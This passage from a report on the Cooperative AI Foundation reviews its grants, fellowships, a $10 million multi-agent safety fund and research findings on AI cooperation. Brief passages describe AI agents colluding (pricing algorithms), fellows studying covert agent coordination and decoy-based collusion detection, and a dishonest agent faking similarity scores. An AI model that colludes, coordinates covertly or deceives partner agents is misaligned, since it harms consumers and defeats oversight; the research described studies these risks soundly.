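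Timing explains other differences between the announced and booked amounts. CAIF announced the Carnegie Mellon grant in 2021, but the £308,855 it booked in 2023 equals only about $393,000. CAIF lists no other grant to the university, so this is probably most of the original award, with the rest booked before July 2022. CAIF probably also booked the Oxford grant, which it first announced as $200,000, before that date. Conditions on a grant can also delay its booking, and two of the three successful proposals in 2024 had them.

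Cornell's grant doesn't fit either explanation. At the exchange rate CAIF used for Stanford, £194,277 equals $247,364, exactly twice the listed sum. Either CAIF listed half of the grant, perhaps one year of a two-year award, or it booked the grant twice.

The 2024 total also includes funding for other organisations' early-career programmes, with £54,544 for MATS and £14,533 for Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS). Tilli and Eddington (2025) reported in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* that one researcher supported through these partnerships worked on measuring the power of AI agents.

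### What five of the grants study

Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab is trying to adapt game theory, which was developed around people and firms, to advanced AI agents. It aims to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation. CAIF contributed $500,000 to help set up the lab, alongside $3 million from CERR. CAIF's grant also supports workshops, online seminars and visiting researchers.

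Vinitsky's project is about adapting to unfamiliar partners. It will first create a population of capable agents that play in many different ways. A new agent then gets a limited number of interactions to work out how its partners behave. To speed this up, the training favours strategies with short descriptions, on the theory that simple strategies are easier to learn and coordinate around.

Taylor is studying how AI systems might acquire unintended goals about other agents, such as spite, which means valuing another's loss for its own sake. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, may not reveal such a goal, because an agent that keeps beating a rival in training could have learned to value either points or the rival's loss. Taylor is investigating whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained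 more behaviour consistent with that goal. If so, developers could change the data to favour cooperative dispositions.

CAIF's first early-career grant funded Hatz's project on coercive capabilities, although Hatz is already an associate professor. CAIF expects most applicants to this track to be within two or three years of their doctorate, but it considers more senior researchers case by case.

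Doshi-Velez's work is the closest of the five to practical use. Humanitarian negotiators often deal with several parties over many rounds, but the standard mathematical models identify the best final coalition and leave out how it forms. The project will train agents to find strategies for building coalitions step by step, and will use language models to extract the important facts from negotiators' case files. The team plans to test the method first with lay users in invented scenarios, then with real frontline negotiators. The second test should be informative because a tool that works in simulation can easily fail on messy case files.

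### The PhD fellowship

CAIF launched its PhD fellowship in autumn 2024. Its accounts and *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) give 150 applications, but CAIF's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives 177. Staff and outside experts assessed applicants on the potential impact of their research, their academic record and their interest in cooperation problems. About 30% of the applications were relevant and of high quality, evidently a much higher share than in the research call.

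CAIF chose 16 fellows, eight as "scholars" with full funding and eight as "affiliates" with more limited benefits. It booked £278,142 for the fellowship in 2024, or about £35,000 per scholar if the scholars received nearly all of it. One fellow, Chandler Smith, already worked for CAIF as a research engineer, and six had supervisors with past or current CAIF research grants. Some overlap is inevitable in a small field, but it means the fellowship partly supports groups CAIF was already funding.

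For its second cohort, CAIF picked 14 PhD fellows from 240 applications, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (6 February 2026). One plans to study how AI agents coordinate covertly, and another will use decoy agents to detect collusion. Scholars could now receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years. CAIF said Scholars ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which implies there were only two or three.

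The third round doesn't cover tuition fees or pay a living stipend. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, which is open until 20 December 2026, gives each fellow $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. The fellowship now mostly helps students who already have funding, whereas it used to let some students do a PhD they might not have been able to afford.

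### The $10 million fund

On 11 June 2026 CAIF announced its largest funding call so far, which offers up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting AI agents. CAIF's partners in the call are Google DeepMind, the philanthropic research funder Schmidt Sciences, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding agency. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the call.

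Projects last one to two years. Tier 1 offers up to $300,000 for exploratory work, and Tier 2 offers $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious projects, so the fund could pay for ten of the largest grants or 33 at the top of Tier 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* sets out four research areas:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic environments, such as virtual marketplaces, in which researchers can test groups of agents.
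- **The science of agent networks:** how groups of agents acquire abilities that their members lack, and how networks fail or become volatile.
- **Agent infrastructure:** stress tests of the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments.
- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor large numbers of deployed agents and limit the harm they cause together.

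These emphasise risks among agents that different people or organisations control. None is mainly about making agents better at cooperating, which was the central aim of CAIF's original mission. This emphasis also makes the fund somewhat less vulnerable to the dual-use objection.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* keeps the old criteria under other names. "Philanthropic fit", for example, is close to neglectedness because it favors problems that commercial interests are unlikely to solve. Companies can take part in a project but cannot lead it, and the fund does not pay for lobbying. According to Granted AI's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the fund also excludes proposals that simply apply standard identity tools, such as blockchain, to AI agents.

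The partners have not published how much each is contributing. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives only the total. CAIF is almost certainly not supplying most of the money, since it spent only about $1.3 million on grants in 2024. Schmidt Sciences also runs the call and normally pays for long projects one year at a time, depending on progress. The call states that a "specific party or parties" will fund each project, so a researcher who wins an award might receive no money from CAIF and have little to do with it.

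Applications closed in August 2026, and the partners promised results in the autumn. As of 26 October, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* listed no announcement of awards.

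## What have its grants and programmes produced?

CAIF's clearest results so far are research papers, several of which test ways to get self-interested AI agents to cooperate. It has also published a long report on multi-agent risks, helped run two contests and trained junior researchers. The effects of this work are much harder to establish.

### Which arrangements get AI agents to cooperate?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements that should, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. All five authors acknowledge CAIF funding, and Emanuel Tewolde also has a CAIF PhD fellowship. The paper appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

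The researchers used six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each one to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. Without any special arrangement, the recent models almost never cooperated, whether or not they reasoned first, but GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most games.

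Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules while keeping the games and models the same:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players get new partners each round and see how those partners behaved before.
- **Mediation:** A player can hand its move to a mediator, which follows rules that everyone knows in advance.
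- **Contracts:** Players agree to pay one another depending on what each of them does.

The models wrote and voted on the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves.

In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If both players sign a contract under which a lone defector gives its partner 2 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so even a completely selfish player should do it.

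The table gives the models' average scores across the four games. A score of 0 corresponds to the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 to the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.227 | Not available |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | Not available |
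| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common. With no arrangement, selection removes the one model that sometimes cooperates. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favours models that cooperate. This is encouraging, but the simulation only changes how common the six models are, and a competitor could train a new model to exploit the others.

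Tewolde and colleagues also proved that all of these arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players. But universal defection remains a stable outcome, so the theorem can't be used to predict what real models will do. The wide spread of scores suggests that some arrangements are much easier for models to use than others. For example, information about a partner's earlier partners lowered the average score, although in theory it should help.

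In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post on CAIF's blog, Tewolde cautioned that the ranking applies only to the versions tested. The reputation games gave models no way to agree on a norm for judging one another's records, and giving them one might improve the results. Contracts had an advantage because the experiment enforced every payment for free, whereas agents from different companies would need a reliable payment system and perhaps a court.

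The averages also don't show which models gained. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude scored 0.557, though with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude was sometimes "overly nice", which would not please an owner who wants a faithful delegate.

### Two related studies

Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, which CAIF helped set up, has also studied how training affects cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of small open models from seven families at three stages: after initial training on text, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

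Seeing more history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the text-only versions, 8 points after training on example answers and 11 points in the final versions. Developers who test a model on single decisions would miss this effect.

The text-only versions were not necessarily better cooperators, as they may have been choosing almost at random. In one game, where players could pay a cost to benefit two others, they gave about 54% of the time, whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. The final versions gave only 9–12% of the time, so further training may partly have made them more responsive to the cost of giving.

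*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which also acknowledges CAIF's support, examines whether models cooperate more with partners that resemble them. Tewolde reports that they generally do. But it made little difference whether the similarity scores came from meaningful tests or were arbitrary, and the models overestimated their similarity to others. If agents relied on such scores in practice, a dishonest agent could probably win their cooperation by faking a high score.

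### Why testing one system at a time isn't enough

CAIF's largest piece of in-house research came out in February 2025. It has 44 authors from about 30 institutions, including several researchers with CAIF grants. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the ways in which groups of agents can fail into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination:** Agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways.
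- **Conflict:** Agents have different goals and miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none.
- **Collusion:** Agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when pricing algorithms keep petrol prices high.

They also describe seven conditions that can lead to these failures, such as private information, feedback loops and difficulty in making credible promises.

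Their main criticism is that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. To illustrate the problem, they trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. A developer who tested either specialised model alone could easily have concluded that it was driving correctly.

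The result is unsurprising because the researchers deliberately taught the models incompatible rules. Cars that could communicate might also avoid the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, but warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as systems become more capable. The CoopEval results fit the warning about conflict, because the newer models cooperated less than GPT-4o without a special arrangement to help them cooperate.

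Hammond and colleagues mostly classify risks. They call for new tests to find out how likely and severe the failures are, and they leave out almost all the benefits of systems with many agents.

### What the contests found

CAIF's first contest, at NeurIPS 2023, was for agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. CAIF says it received 672 submissions from 117 teams, and *Melting Pot Contest* reports that several of them beat the established baselines.

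For the Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024, CAIF and its partners switched to language models. Every contestant wrote code around the same small model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so nobody could win by paying for a better one. The code could, for example, give an agent a lasting memory or do its calculations.

The agents played in five kinds of text-based scenario:

- Friends choose which pub to visit.
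- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Reality-show contestants play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The organisers kept the final scenarios secret. In some, an agent was placed among many copies of itself, and in others it joined a group that already had its own habits. Agents scored well when they found ways for everyone to gain.

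In its 2024 accounts, the Cooperative AI Foundation reported 878 submissions from 197 participants and said that 15 beat the best baseline agent. The 878 were submission attempts. Only 25 teams entered the final evaluation, according to the foundation's *Concordia Contest*, so the success rate was 15 of 25 rather than 15 of 878.

The later write-up, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), found that only five agents did significantly better than a baseline agent designed to act rationally. Most did about as well as the baseline or worse. The two counts probably differ because CAIF had only ranked the agents, while the write-up counted those whose lead over the baseline was unlikely to be due to chance.

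The average score was 0.426 out of 1. Agents struggled most in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

It is unclear how much of this came from a lack of cooperative skill. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned the agents too closely to them. Gemma 2 also sometimes failed to produce meaningful answers. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best agents of late 2026 can do, though the scenarios could still be useful for testing those agents.

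CAIF's main aim for the contest was to build a community of researchers. One participant, Tewolde, went on to lead CoopEval as a CAIF PhD fellow. Another, Akash Kundu, joined CAIF's fellowship in Cape Town and co-led the study of similarity between models.

### Training and events

The Cape Town programme ran for three months and ended in April 2026. It had 10 fellows from eight countries and accepted about one applicant in 100, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme, while CAIF provided research oversight and some of the money. Two fellows built a tool to test whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion. Another designed a benchmark for how well agents decide when to share private information.

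CAIF also held a four-day summer school in California in 2024, with 46 attendees, mostly students who had just started a PhD or hoped to start one soon. It held further schools in 2025 and 2026. It runs retreats for senior researchers, which had 38 participants in 2024. That year it also published an online curriculum, part of which Impact Academy India used in a course on AI safety careers.

CAIF has also paid for places on other organisations' programmes. Tilli and Eddington reported in July 2025 that both researchers it had supported at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were continuing their projects and hoped to publish papers. One was studying how well language models judge their own knowledge and predict what others know.

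### Influence on policy

The main policy influence CAIF claims is on the European Union's Code of Practice, which is meant to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. During the 2024 consultation, CAIF presented a shortened draft of its multi-agent risks report and joined the working groups on classifying and reducing risks. It later reported that most of its additions on multi-agent risks had entered "subsequent iterations" of the Code.

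This claim is about drafts, and CAIF did not list its additions in the accounts or state which remained in the final text. Other participants may have asked for the same changes, and adding a risk to a list does not necessarily oblige developers to test for it. CAIF could resolve most of these uncertainties by publishing its proposals alongside the final wording.

Its other policy work is at an earlier stage. CAIF funded the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to study how interactions between AI agents could threaten international security, partly to make diplomats more aware of the risks. In September 2026 it published a memo on principles and thresholds for governing systems with many agents.

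### How much of this is due to CAIF?

Introducing CAIF's first impact report in March 2025, Tilli wrote that the foundation's work typically takes years to have measurable effects and that many of its grants were still running. The report therefore focused on what CAIF had done and why it expected this to help.

Most of CAIF's early evidence comes from surveys. After the 2024 summer school, 74% of attendees (about 34 people) said it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Most senior researchers at that year's retreat said it had led to new projects or collaborations. These answers are good evidence that people found the events worthwhile, and CAIF can use them to improve future events. But the students had chosen to attend a school on cooperative AI, so many were probably heading for the field already. Motivation can also fade once a student has to find a supervisor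 or a job.

Attendance figures and application numbers mainly measure interest. To estimate its effect, CAIF could compare the people it accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Its fellowships attract enough applicants to make this possible, although the groups would be small. If most of the rejected applicants were also working on cooperative AI three years later, the programmes would have made less difference than their alumni's careers suggest.

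Papers are better evidence because other researchers can check and use them. Peer reviewers at ICML and NeurIPS also gave an outside judgement of the research, but they did not assess whether it would have happened without CAIF.

It is often impossible to tell from a paper's acknowledgements how much CAIF's funding contributed. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) thanks CAIF along with eight other companies and programmes, and lists American military research funding. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) had only one author with a CAIF fellowship, Shashank Reddy, and the fellowship covered part of Reddy's support. CAIF's contribution to CoopEval is even harder to separate, because Macroscopic Ventures, CAIF's main funder, also supported the work directly. CAIF provided only a small share of the money that set up Conitzer's laboratory, so most of the laboratory's output can't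 be credited to CAIF.

CAIF's effect is easier to see when it pays for a particular job. Its early grant to Jakob Foerster's laboratory at Oxford paid for the group's first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, who later became one of the main contributors to the multi-agent risks report. Foerster might have found the money elsewhere, and CAIF staff claim only that the grant helped the laboratory grow faster.
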